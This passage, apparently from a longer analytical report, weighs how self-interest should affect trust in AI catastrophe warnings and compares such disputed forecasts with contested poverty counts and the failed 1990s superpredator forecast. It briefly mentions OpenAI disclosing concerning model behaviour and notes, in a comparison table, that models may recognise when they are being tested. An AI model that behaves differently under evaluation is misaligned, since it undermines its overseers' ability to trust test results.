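A debunking argument is meant to undermine a belief by exposing its historical or psychological causes. Srinivasan's earliest example comes from the Greek thinker Xenophanes, who said that if cattle could paint, they would paint gods that looked like cattle. This suggests that vanity would have led the Greeks to imagine human gods whether or not such gods existed, though it does not prove that the gods look nothing like people. A critic of the AI companies can similarly argue that an executive would believe her product was very powerful whatever the facts were.

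Srinivasan doubts that such arguments can show that someone lacks knowledge. The debunker has to say what method produced the belief, and the choice of description often assumes the answer. A critic might say that Amodei believes whatever suits Anthropic, while Amodei might say that he believes what he has learned from years of watching AI models improve. Both descriptions could fit him, so choosing between them requires other evidence, such as his public worries about superintelligence years before Anthropic existed.

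She adds that debunking tends to defeat itself, because the debunker's own standards also have a history. Her argument mainly concerns moral, religious and metaphysical beliefs, which people can seldom test. But some predictions about AI come with dates, so the public can eventually check them without working out why anyone made them.

In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), part of which Eagleton (1994) reprints in *Ideology*, the philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguishes three grounds on which critics call a set of beliefs an ideology. The beliefs may be mistaken or poorly supported, they may help one group dominate another, or people may have adopted them for discreditable reasons. A belief can help a group dominate others and still be true. Geuss thinks an unsavoury history is a reason to examine a belief more carefully than usual, but not in itself a good reason to reject it.

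A reader can check whether a belief comes true because people act on it. If the head of every AI company believes the others will never slow down, they will all race and all turn out to be right. Geuss sees nothing wrong with holding such a belief unless people use it to justify their actions as if it described something beyond their control.

### How far to move

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a way to work out how much a speaker's interest should matter. Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10 per cent means odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is

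posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

In this example, with invented numbers, a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real. An AI company would issue a warning with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not, since warnings also bring it attention. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so the company's warning raises the listener's odds from 1:9 to 1.5:9, a probability of about 14 per cent. An expert with nothing to gain would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it were not. That ratio is 4.5, so the expert's warning would raise the listener's belief from 10 per cent to about 33 per cent.

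If the listener decides that the company would have issued the warning whether or not the danger was real, the likelihood ratio is 1 and her estimate of the risk returns to 10 per cent. It does not fall to zero, because the company's self-interest is not evidence against the danger.

Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, use the same rule to show that there is a limit to how much a speaker of doubtful reliability can change a listener's mind. Suppose that in four cases out of seven the company warns with probability 0.9 whatever the facts, and otherwise speaks as the expert would. That produces the company's figures of 0.9 and 0.6. If its honest judgement then improved until it never produced a false alarm, the company's warning would still raise the listener's belief to only 16 per cent. Such a company would do better to publish evidence that other people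 can check.

Hahn and colleagues also tested the intuitions of 97 sixth-form students in Wales. In one dialogue, a speaker claimed that a drug was safe because experiments had found no side effects. Versions of the dialogue varied the number of experiments (one or fifty) and where the speaker had read about them (the journal *Science* or a circular email). The students found the claim more convincing with fifty experiments and when the source was *Science*, and the number of experiments made more difference when the source was *Science*.

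A warning could even be a reason to worry less. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes an uninformative source from an "anti-reliable" one, whose claims are evidence of the opposite, such as a used-car dealer who praises one car over another. An AI company could be anti-reliable if firms with deadly products kept quiet to avoid lawsuits while firms with harmless ones called them dangerous to make them seem powerful. If the company would warn with probability 0.3 when the danger was real and 0.6 when it was not, a listener who thought the danger 10 per cent likely should lower that to about 5 per cent after a warning. Anyone who finds Anthropic's warnings reassuring has to argue that the company is more likely to warn when the danger is not real, which is a much stronger claim than that the warnings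 help to sell Claude.

In experiments by Collins and colleagues, people trusted a source less after it said something they did not expect. This is reasonable up to a point. In the earlier example, the listener starts with a 43 per cent chance (three in seven) that the company is speaking as an expert would, and she should lower it to 18 per cent after the warning. Someone who already thought the danger 80 per cent likely should lower it only to 39 per cent. The two can therefore disagree about the company's honesty because they disagreed about AI beforehand. But if the sceptic distrusts the company only because its warning sounds absurd, she cannot use her distrust as a further argument against the warning, because she would be counting the same doubt twice.

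### People who gain from calm

Huang told CBS News there was a "0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world and called the warnings "not grounded in science". Demand for Nvidia's chips had by then raised the company's value to $5.3 trillion, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. Limits on training AI would probably reduce that demand. Suppose a chip maker had a 90 per cent chance of denying the danger if it were unreal and an 80 per cent chance if it were real. A listener who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the danger was real should then lower that estimate to about 9 per cent after hearing the denial.

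Taken literally, a probability of zero is also a strange starting point, because multiplying zero odds by any likelihood ratio still gives zero, so no evidence could change Huang's mind. But he was speaking only about 2030, and Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?* reports that he thinks AI carries some risk. It also reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10 per cent. The two estimates cover different periods, and neither comes from a tested model.

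Huang also claims that companies calling for a slowdown want to escape liability. "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have," he said, according to the Financial Express article *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*. Readers can check this claim against the companies' proposals. Anthropic's October draft, for example, would have overridden some state laws but also required independent evaluation of the most powerful models.

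Investors such as David Sacks also have an interest in public calm about AI, as does a president in office during an investment boom. Alarm helps legislators who want authority over the companies. Huang agrees with President Trump that the industry needs no more guardrails.

The interests of rival companies are harder to interpret. Amazon, which rents computing power to AI developers, has not backed an industry-wide slowdown. Elon Musk has endorsed Amodei's call for one. Critics could say he did so because a slowdown would let xAI catch up, but if he had opposed it, they could have said he feared it would keep xAI behind the leaders. His commercial interest is therefore little help in judging his endorsement.

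Rivals may be more likely to expose each other's exaggerations when their interests are opposed. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that competition between interested speakers is generally not enough to bring out all the relevant information if the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, though it can work better when the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed. Their model assumes information that the decision-maker can verify, but in the AI dispute much of the evidence is inside the companies. Nvidia and Anthropic also both prosper when spending on AI grows, so neither has much reason to tell the public that AI is less capable than it looks.

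### The comparison with tobacco

In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies, which profited from doubt, met and decided to respond to findings about smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decision-making, sees the AI companies' talk of future danger as a new and duplicitous strategy. He writes that even the nuclear energy industry always played down its risks.

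The contrast with cigarette companies can also be a reason to believe the warning. Those companies would have denied the danger whether or not smoking caused cancer, so their denials were almost worthless as evidence. If firms with dangerous products usually deny the danger, one possible explanation for a company calling its own product dangerous is that it is telling the truth.

But a company usually risks less by warning about the future than by admitting that it has already hurt someone. Kayser-Bril reports that when Meta and YouTube were accused in court in 2026 of designing addictive systems, their experts argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products. Admissions about particular events are therefore better evidence than general alarm. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, which gave lawmakers a reason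 to demand tighter oversight.

Kayser-Bril also observes that none of the executives who called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 abided by it. Musk, who signed the call, launched xAI that July. This is a reason to question his sincerity, but the warning could still be correct.

Nvidia is more like the cigarette companies, since it profits if people doubt the danger. The resemblance does not show that Huang is wrong. Scientists had already linked smoking to cancer by 1953, whereas no study has measured the risk of extinction from AI. AlgorithmWatch also has an interest, because it competes for attention with the people issuing these warnings. However, Müller and Spielkamp write in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that the group takes long-term risks seriously as well as current ones.

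### Costly statements and shared friends

Courts have long given weight to statements that harm the speaker. American federal rules normally exclude second-hand testimony, but they allow some statements so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if he believed them true.

An employee who gives up valuable shares to warn the public, as Jacob Coxon probably did, deserves similar weight. Suppose such an employee has a 30 per cent chance of speaking out if the danger is real and a 3 per cent chance if it is not. The warning is then ten times as likely if the danger is real, so the listener's belief in the danger rises from 10 to about 53 per cent. This holds even though most such employees would stay silent in either case.

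There are two reasons to use a smaller ratio. First, a sacrifice shows that the speaker is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. A retired transit worker in New York spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements announcing that Judgement Day would begin in May 2011. Second, a large company has so many employees that one may well resign over a danger that does not exist. If each of 3,000 employees had a one in a thousand chance of resigning in such a false alarm, there would be a 95 per cent chance of at least one resignation. How many people left and what they knew are therefore better evidence than the fact that somebody left.

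Agreement among many speakers is also weaker evidence when they are repeating one another. If three disinterested experts, each with a ratio of 4.5, reach their views independently, their warnings together raise the listener's belief from 10 to 91 per cent. If two of them are just repeating the third, the belief rises only to 33 per cent, the same as after one warning.

Some warnings about AI come from people with the same funders and friends. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. The money helped create a pool of people who went to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The campaign group ControlAI has since paid for videos by popular YouTube presenters. One of these reached 1.6 million views, while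 the videos on the group's own channel had just over 8,000 views combined in 2025 and 2026. A viewer who hears the warning from a favourite presenter and then from a government adviser may be hearing from the same small group both times.

People who warn of catastrophe may be right even if they share funders. Donors may have found people who were already worried, and experts may agree because they have read the same good argument. That argument deserves close examination, but it should count only once, however many people repeat it. People with similar careers can also disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared computing's highest award for their work on neural networks, but Hinton and Bengio warn of catastrophe, while LeCun doubts that present systems are about to become uncontrollable. Agreement among people who deny the danger calls for the same caution, since investors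 and chip makers who do business with one another are not independent witnesses either.

### Who should hold the control

A speaker's self-interest matters more when the speaker also wants the authority that the warning is used to justify. Listeners can check a biased warning against other evidence, and with enough evidence the speaker's motives hardly matter. A biased controller is harder to correct for because it keeps making new decisions, often out of sight. Even if Amodei is right about the botnet, Anthropic could be a poor judge of how fast its competitors should be allowed to go.

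Srinivasan thinks some histories of ideas are valuable because they trace whose power an idea helps to entrench, leaving aside whether it is true. One of her examples is the historian Samuel Moyn, who suggests that talk of human rights has legitimized Western intervention since the end of colonial rule. The philosopher John Tasioulas objects that this confuses human rights with the imperfect measures people take in their name. A defender of AI warnings could similarly object that regulatory capture is a fault in the remedy and doesn't make the danger less real. That is correct, but people deciding who should control AI have to choose among remedies, so they need to consider such faults.

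For Geuss, one mark of ideology is the false belief that one group's interest is everyone's. When CBS News asked why Americans should trust him on safety, Huang answered that Nvidia's success was "directly connected to the safe deployment of products and services". That connection holds only as long as harm to the public also harms Nvidia, which can sell a chip before anyone knows whether the model trained on it is safe. An AI company that believes its own lead protects the world similarly assumes that its interest is the public's. Huang opposes bans on selling American technology in China and said he wanted to discuss global standards for AI with President Xi Jinping. His commercial interest is a good reason not to let him write those standards, though it does not show that the bans work.

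People who warn of a catastrophe can avoid much of the suspicion of self-interest by asking for somebody else to have the authority. Molina and Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, but they did not ask to run the refrigerator industry. An AI company could likewise support giving authority to an evaluator that it neither chooses nor pays.

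## How are disputed claims about poverty and crime tested?

The World Bank lends money to poor countries and counts the world's poor, so it has a stake in what its figures show. In the Bank's *Principles and Practice in Measuring Global Poverty* (2016), a staff member complains that people criticise the Bank for showcasing its success when the number falls, and accuse it of "rigging the numbers so that we can stay in business a little longer" when it rises. The more serious critics have examined how the Bank produces the number rather than its motives.

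### From an interview to a global count

The poverty count starts with interviewers asking households what they consume. The World Bank converts the answers into dollars using purchasing power parities (PPPs), which compare what the same goods cost in different countries. If goods that cost $1 in the United States cost 20 rupees in India, an Indian's daily consumption of 60 rupees counts as $3, regardless of the market exchange rate.

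Countries run their surveys in different years, and some run them rarely. The Bank updates old results by assuming that everyone's income has grown at the same rate as the national economy. If the rich have taken most of a country's growth, this makes its poor look better off than they are. Finally, the Bank counts everyone living on less than a fixed amount, the international poverty line.

The international poverty line comes from the poorest countries' own definitions of poverty. According to the World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025), researchers in 1990 found that six very poor countries set their national lines at about $1 per person per day. The Bank now uses the median of the lines it has from low-income countries, which in 2025 was Burkina Faso's $3.04, out of 23 countries, rounded to $3.00.

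### The June 2025 revision

When the World Bank replaced its poverty line of $2.15 a day with one of $3, its estimate of the number of people in extreme poverty in 2022 rose from 713 million to 838 million. The increase came from a change in measurement, not from people becoming poorer, because both estimates were for the same year. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) separates the causes of the increase by recalculating the figure for 2024.

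| Data used | Poverty line | People below it in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Old surveys and prices | $2.15 (2017 prices) | 692 million |
| New surveys and prices, with the line raised only for inflation | $2.38 (2021 prices) | About 540 million |
| New surveys and prices, with the new line | $3.00 (2021 prices) | 817 million |

The new surveys and prices removed about 150 million people from the count because they showed that the world's poorest could buy more than the Bank had thought. The higher line then added about 277 million. For example, a woman in Mali who lived on $2.70 a day was above the inflation-adjusted line but below the new one, so the revision counted her as extremely poor although she was no worse off.

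American inflation accounts for 23 cents of the poverty line's 85-cent rise, and changes in relative prices between countries account for another 8. Most of the rest came from governments, largely in West Africa, that raised their estimates of what basic needs cost after adopting more detailed household surveys, which recorded more non-food spending. Mali's national line rose from $1.95 to $3.41.

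The World Bank concluded that "the world is poorer than we thought". That conclusion is defensible if the new national poverty lines reflect the cost of basic needs more accurately, but the higher count of poor people alone does not support it.

The table cannot separate the effect of new surveys from that of new prices, but India's figures show how much a survey's questions can matter. In 2011–12 Indian statisticians asked some households about all their spending over the previous 30 days, and asked others about only the previous week for foods such as milk and eggs. People remembered more of their food spending when asked about the shorter period. Data For India's *Changes in the World Bank's measurement of poverty in India* reports that switching to the shorter period alone lowered the country's extreme poverty rate for that year from 23 to 16 per cent.

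The India Forum's *Oops! ... The World Bank Did it Again* (2025), by the poverty researcher Michailis Moatsos, breaks down the effect of the 2025 revision on India. New survey data removed 125 million Indians from the global poverty count for 2021, and new price data added back 48 million, a figure that seems to include the effect of the higher poverty line.

Better surveys haven't ended the argument over poverty in India. The Bank estimates that 5.3 per cent of Indians were below the new poverty line in 2022–23, a figure the government quickly publicised. The India Forum's *The Great Indian Poverty Debate* cites other estimates for the same year, ranging from 9.9 to 26.4 per cent.

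### Does the line measure anything?

In *How Not to Count the Poor*, first circulated in 2002, the economist Sanjay Reddy and the philosopher Thomas Pogge argued that the Bank had never defined what a person needs to avoid poverty and had started from an amount of money instead. They also objected to its use of PPPs, which reflect the prices of everything an economy consumes, while the poor spend most of their money on food. If haircuts and domestic servants are very cheap in a country but rice is not, a general PPP makes a labourer who buys mainly rice look richer than he is.

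Martin Ravallion, an economist at the Bank who had helped create the dollar-a-day line, replied that the line was meant only to be typical of those in poor countries. A higher line would produce a higher count, but he thought this didn't show that the Bank was underestimating poverty, just as measuring in inches doesn't underestimate length. Setting the line low also had an advantage, because hardly anyone could deny that the people below it were poor. Reddy and Pogge (2002) answered him paragraph by paragraph and still recommended that people stop using the Bank's estimates.

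Reddy and Pogge wanted each country to calculate the cost of meeting the same basic needs, such as adequate food. Ravallion objected that people can get 2,100 calories a day in many ways, at very different prices. Reddy proposed using the cheapest way available to each household. This makes the standard clearer, but few people live on the cheapest possible calories. Somebody would still have to decide how much variety counts as a need.

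Ravallion's comparison with a ruler also works only if the line stays fixed. Deaton (2010) argued that an earlier revision had updated the line inappropriately, adding nearly half a billion people to the count of the poor. India had grown too rich to belong to the group of countries whose lines the Bank averaged, and removing its low line raised the average. In 2016 a commission set up by the Bank advised it to leave the line unchanged until 2030 and also to publish a measure based on the cost of basic needs. According to Moatsos, the Bank rejected the second recommendation because it did not want to tell countries how to define poverty, and it has changed the line twice since.

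Moatsos tested the Bank's approach on the European Union, where researchers had already calculated what a comparable standard of living cost in each country. When he replaced the researchers' national lines with a single median line, the number of poor people fell by 82 per cent in Finland and rose by 56 per cent in Romania. The critics are therefore right to distrust the Bank's line when comparing poverty between countries. The Bank recommends national lines for policy within a country. The critics have less reason to ignore the Bank's global trend, because a revision usually moves the whole series up or down.

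### Two centuries of poverty

In January 2019 Bill Gates shared a chart based on the work of Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, in which extreme poverty fell from 94 per cent of the world's population in 1820 to about 10 per cent in 2015. The anthropologist Jason Hickel attacked the chart in the *Guardian*, pointing out that researchers had derived the figures before 1981 from estimates of national income, not household surveys. He thought these estimates missed much of what people once got from land and forests they held in common. For example, a family that lost its forest to a colonial plantation and went to work on the plantation would have more money but might have less to eat.

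Roser and his colleague Joe Hasell replied that historians' estimates do try to include food people grew or gathered for themselves, and that other evidence also shows great improvement. Around 1800, roughly four in ten children died before age five, compared with fewer than one in twenty-five today. Hickel and Dylan Sullivan later argued that wages, heights and death rates had worsened in many regions as colonial powers drew them into the world economy, and that most of the improvement came in the twentieth century.

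There is too little evidence to settle how poor the world was in 1820. Moatsos, who dislikes the World Bank's method, has used the cost of basic needs to estimate that about three-quarters of people were extremely poor then. That is well below 94 per cent but still implies a very large fall since. Even for 1950, when about 60 per cent of people may have been extremely poor, the Bank's *Extreme Poverty* warns that its extrapolations carry "significant uncertainty".

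The disagreement about poverty since 1990 is mostly about where to set the poverty line. The World Bank's *Poverty* puts the number of people living on less than $3 a day at 2.3 billion in 1990 and 811 million in 2026. Hickel prefers a line of about $7.40 in 2011 prices, which is closer to the $8.30 the Bank uses for upper-middle-income countries. The number of people below $8.30 rose slightly, from 3.7 billion in 1990 to 3.8 billion in 2022, but their share of the world's population fell from about 70 to 48 per cent because the population grew so much.

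Repeated surveys have established that the share of people in poverty has fallen since 1990, whether the poverty line is set at $3 or $8.30. China does not account for the whole decline, since extreme poverty outside China fell from 33 per cent in 1990 to 12 per cent in 2025, according to Our World in Data (2026). The surveys also show that progress has nearly stopped. They cannot determine which line is the right standard, or whether a falling share matters more than a rising number of poor people.

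The causes of the fall in poverty are also disputed. Hickel credits East Asian governments that protected their own industries, while others credit open markets, and both can cite the same fall in Chinese poverty. Whether rich countries owe money to the poor depends on a moral argument about their part in causing poverty and their duty to relieve it. Pogge calculated from the Bank's figures for 2005 that raising everyone to $2 a day would take only 1.3 per cent of global income, but this shows only that the world could afford it.

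### Poor people as a problem to manage

Escobar (1995), in *The Making and Unmaking of the Third World Through Development*, was more concerned with what counting the poor allowed experts to do than with whether they counted correctly. He argued that after 1945 development agencies created "abnormalities", such as the illiterate, the malnourished and the landless peasant, which they would later treat and reform. A squatter in Mexico City, a Nepalese peasant and a Tuareg nomad became examples of the same condition. Their poverty then looked like a technical problem for professionals, as rural poverty in Lesotho did to the planners of Thaba-Tseka.

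Escobar's best evidence comes from the Bank's loan agreements of the late 1940s and 1950s, which required borrowing governments to give the Bank any information it asked for and to let its officials visit any part of the country. The Bank thus gained authority to study poverty through its loans. Escobar did not think anyone had planned the whole system, and he acknowledged that people's material hardship was real and needed attention.

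Escobar also claimed that efforts to erase underdevelopment ended up "multiplying it to infinity". This fits the evidence badly as a claim about hardship, since the death rate of children under five fell by more than half between 1990 and 2022. It is more plausible as a claim about how many people experts classify as needing help. The 2025 revision added 125 million people to that category at once, but it did not give the Bank any new power over the woman in Mali. To show that classifying people leads to controlling them, Escobar would need to compare what agencies did in places they classified differently, but he offers only broad history.

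### The superpredator forecast

In the United States, violent crime by teenagers rose sharply in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In 1995 the political scientist James Q. Wilson warned that by the end of the decade the country would have a million more people aged 14 to 17. He expected half of them to be boys and 6 per cent of those boys to become repeat offenders, which meant 30,000 more young muggers, killers and thieves. The 6 per cent came from a study of boys born in Philadelphia in 1945. About 6 per cent of the boys in the study had come to police attention at least five times, and they accounted for more than half of the whole group's recorded offences.

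John DiIulio, then a professor at Princeton, called these boys "super-predators" in a November 1995 magazine article, *The Coming of the Super-Predators*. He thought that they feared neither arrest nor prison, and that each generation was about three times as dangerous as the last. In 1996 he forecast that there would be 270,000 more of them by 2010 than in 1990.

DiIulio's arithmetic was poor. The legal scholar Franklin Zimring pointed out that DiIulio had counted 6 per cent of the expected increase in boys of all ages, including toddlers, as future superpredators. The same method would have counted about 2 million superpredators among the roughly 35 million boys already in the country, when police were making about 150,000 juvenile arrests a year for serious violent crimes.

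Between 1992 and 1997, 45 states made it easier to try juveniles as adults, which took authority over them away from juvenile courts. The superpredator forecast, often blamed for these laws, probably did more to justify and extend the movement than to start it. About 40 states had already changed their rules by the end of 1995, only weeks after DiIulio's article appeared. A 1996 House bill, originally called the Violent Youth Predator Act, did not become law.

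The teenage population grew as expected, but the crime wave did not come. Juvenile arrests for murder had peaked in 1993, before DiIulio wrote, and by 2000 they had fallen by more than two-thirds. The juvenile arrest rate for serious violent crime fell by about 40 per cent between 1994 and 2000, and by 2010 it was less than half its peak.

A defender could say that the warning worked because the harsher laws prevented the disaster, but if the threat of adult prison deterred these boys, DiIulio was wrong to think that they did not fear it. Locking up the most violent boys could still have prevented some crimes, but arrests had started to fall before most of the new laws could have had much effect.

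DiIulio later expressed regret, and in 2012 he joined other criminologists in telling the Supreme Court that the forecast had been wrong. The court ruled that year that states could not make life without parole mandatory for murderers under 18. More than 2,000 people were then serving such sentences.

### Checking the claims

Researchers can study the effect of adult courts by comparing places. Jeffrey Fagan followed 15- and 16-year-olds charged with robbery or burglary in the early 1980s in neighbouring parts of New York and New Jersey. New York tried them in adult courts, and New Jersey in juvenile courts. Among those charged with robbery, police were more likely to rearrest the New York teenagers, but he found no clear difference among those charged with burglary. In 2007 an American public health task force reviewed this and similar studies and concluded that juveniles sent to adult courts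 generally went on to commit more violence than those kept in juvenile courts. It could not tell whether the laws deterred other teenagers. The economist Steven Levitt had found in 1998 that harsher punishment did reduce juvenile crime, so the question of deterrence remained open even after the forecast had failed.

Officials can also measure crime and poverty repeatedly. Wilson's deadline was only five years away, and police were already counting arrests every year. The World Bank revises its poverty figures as it receives data from countries where it had been guessing. In September 2025 the World Bank (2025) raised its estimate of extreme poverty in 2024 from 10.0 to 10.3 per cent, in an update that included new data from Nigeria. In March 2026 the World Bank (2026) raised the figure for 2024 again, to 10.4 per cent, in an update that included new data from Pakistan.

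Arrests can fall even when crime does not, so the American government also interviews tens of thousands of households a year about crimes they have suffered, including those they never reported. Victims' accounts of who attacked them also showed a steep fall in serious violence by juveniles after 1993. Arrest records and interviews have different weaknesses, so their agreement is more convincing, just as old people's memories and air photographs supported each other in Kissidougou.

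Deaton argued for wider use of surveys in which people in many countries judge their own lives. Their answers would not depend on purchasing power parities (PPPs), though people may judge themselves by local standards. Poverty surveys usually ask for less of people's own judgment. An interviewer may ask a farmer in Mali what she ate last week, but not how much a person needs to live decently or who should decide what to do if she has too little.

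## How do disputed claims about AI catastrophe differ from disputed claims about poverty?

If the World Bank has miscounted the poor in a district of Mali, a better survey will probably reveal the mistake. An interviewer can also go back to a farmer there next year and ask her again what she ate. Nobody can check a forecast of an AI catastrophe this way, because no such catastrophe has happened.

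Researchers disagree about whether the most worrying AI systems exist yet, while experts on poverty have no comparable dispute about whether poor people exist. In October 2026 the website Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26.2 per cent thought AI could already improve itself with little human help, while 2.9 per cent thought it never would. The poll is too small to show what the field believes.

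| | Poverty | AI catastrophe | What the difference implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Billions of people over many decades | None on the scale people fear | Waiting for a measured rate means letting disasters happen |
| Pace of change | Years | Months | Test results soon go out of date |
| Who holds the evidence | Mostly governments, but outsiders can interview households | Largely the developers | Developers should have to produce evidence |
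| Successful prevention | Fewer poor people | Looks like a false alarm | A quiet year settles little |
| Mistakes | Often fatal to individuals, but governments can correct the policy | Possibly permanent | There is more reason to act early, with measures that people can undo |
| Effect of being studied | People forget, or say what they think the interviewer wants | Models may recognise a test | Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one |
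| Testimony | Separate households can confirm each other | Models repeat their training | Records of behaviour are better than a model's account of itself |

### Nothing to count

John DiIulio had a base rate from a study of almost ten thousand boys in Philadelphia, though he misused it. Someone forecasting an AI catastrophe first has to decide which past cases are comparable. People have introduced thousands of technologies without wiping themselves out, which makes extinction look very unlikely. But AI more capable than people might be more like a new species than a new tool, and many large animals died out after humans reached their continents. The two comparisons lead to very different estimates of the risk, and neither is obviously right.

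Counting the years without a catastrophe helps only a little in judging the risk from AI. Ten years without an AI catastrophe would be compatible with a serious risk, just as eighty years without a nuclear war are. Those ten years would also be weak evidence about next year's models if the new models could do things that earlier ones could not. The count is useless for estimating the risk of extinction, because anyone alive to make it will find that humanity has survived so far.

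It is also hard to tell whether precautions have worked. In the late 1990s governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computer programs that stored years as two digits and might have failed on 1 January 2000. Little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger had been small. Some countries that spent much less also had few serious failures, which suggests that part of the money was wasted. But those countries may have benefited from repairs that software companies made elsewhere.

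Controls on AI would leave the same uncertainty. Suppose a listener thinks a danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary, and that controls would cut the chance of catastrophe from a real danger to 3 per cent over ten years. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is then 97 per cent if the danger is real and 100 per cent if it is imaginary, so after such a decade she should still think there is a 49 per cent chance that the danger was real. She would learn much more from a record of attacks that the safeguards had stopped, or from a test of the same model with its safeguards removed.

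Errors about poverty can also be irreversible, as when a child dies because officials underestimated hunger. But the officials can still find the mistake and feed other children. After an extinction, nobody could correct the policy, which is a reason not to demand the same proof before acting.

Precautions against AI catastrophe can also be irreversible. If people set up an authority that nobody can remove, they cannot correct the mistake, whereas a one-year delay ends after a year. Even a delay could lead to deaths if it postpones a lifesaving treatment. James Lewis of CSIS argues that rules based on exaggerated fears would hold back economies and harm poor people more than elites. The irreversibility of extinction is therefore a reason to act early, but preferably through measures that people can later end.

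### What experts believe

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, used 19,874 email addresses to invite researchers who had published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10 per cent replied.

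Grace's team asked how likely it was that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of the 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent.

If everyone who ignored the invitation thought the risk was below 10 per cent, the share of researchers who put it at 10 per cent or more would be about 4 per cent instead of 51. That assumption is extreme, and it isn't clear which way the real bias runs. Worried researchers may be keener to answer questions about extinction. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, and Portfolio reports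 that staff at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to, were probably underrepresented. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* to misunderstandings that she thinks have led people to underrate the survey.

The answers also depend on the wording. The researchers surveyed thought there was an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When Grace's team asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date moved to 2098. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents did not have a settled forecast. Answers to the extinction questions varied less. In the previous survey, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

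A person can think extinction fairly likely and still worry more about something else. Karanam's team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what kept them up at night and found "a very different story" from the headlines, she writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Only 3 per cent of them named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey also disagreed about which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, with 34 per cent choosing a faster one, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one.

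News coverage can also change what a figure means. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines about the previous survey that said researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity, although the question had also covered permanent disempowerment. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent covered "the next decade", but the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which ends several years sooner.

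*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) sets Hubinger's estimate beside others. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the risk at about 50 per cent without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if nobody regulated AI or coordinated a slowdown. The three estimates cannot be meaningfully averaged because they do not share the same period and conditions.

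The choice of respondents also matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at an event on the subject at Harvard gave a median estimate of about 50 per cent, compared with the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, and the organisers had also changed the question slightly.

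### Where to set the line

Raising the poverty line from $2.15 to $3 a day can add hundreds of millions of people to the count of the poor. Estimates of AI risk can vary even more depending on what forecasters count as a disaster.

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on other questions. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert saw a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median was 70 per cent for superforecasters and 35 per cent for the public.

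The institute also asked about an AI catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive (10 per cent is now about 800 million) died within five years. The experts' median estimates depended on how fast AI progressed up to 2030.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

With rapid progress, raising the threshold from 50 deaths to 800 million thus lowers the estimate for 2050 from about 62 per cent to 5. (The 62 per cent covers all rates of progress, so the comparison is approximate.)

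*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. The definition also included civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion in damage in 2005. A reader who takes "catastrophe" to mean the end of the world will therefore misunderstand the finding, much as someone who hears "extreme poverty" may not realise that the poverty line has moved.

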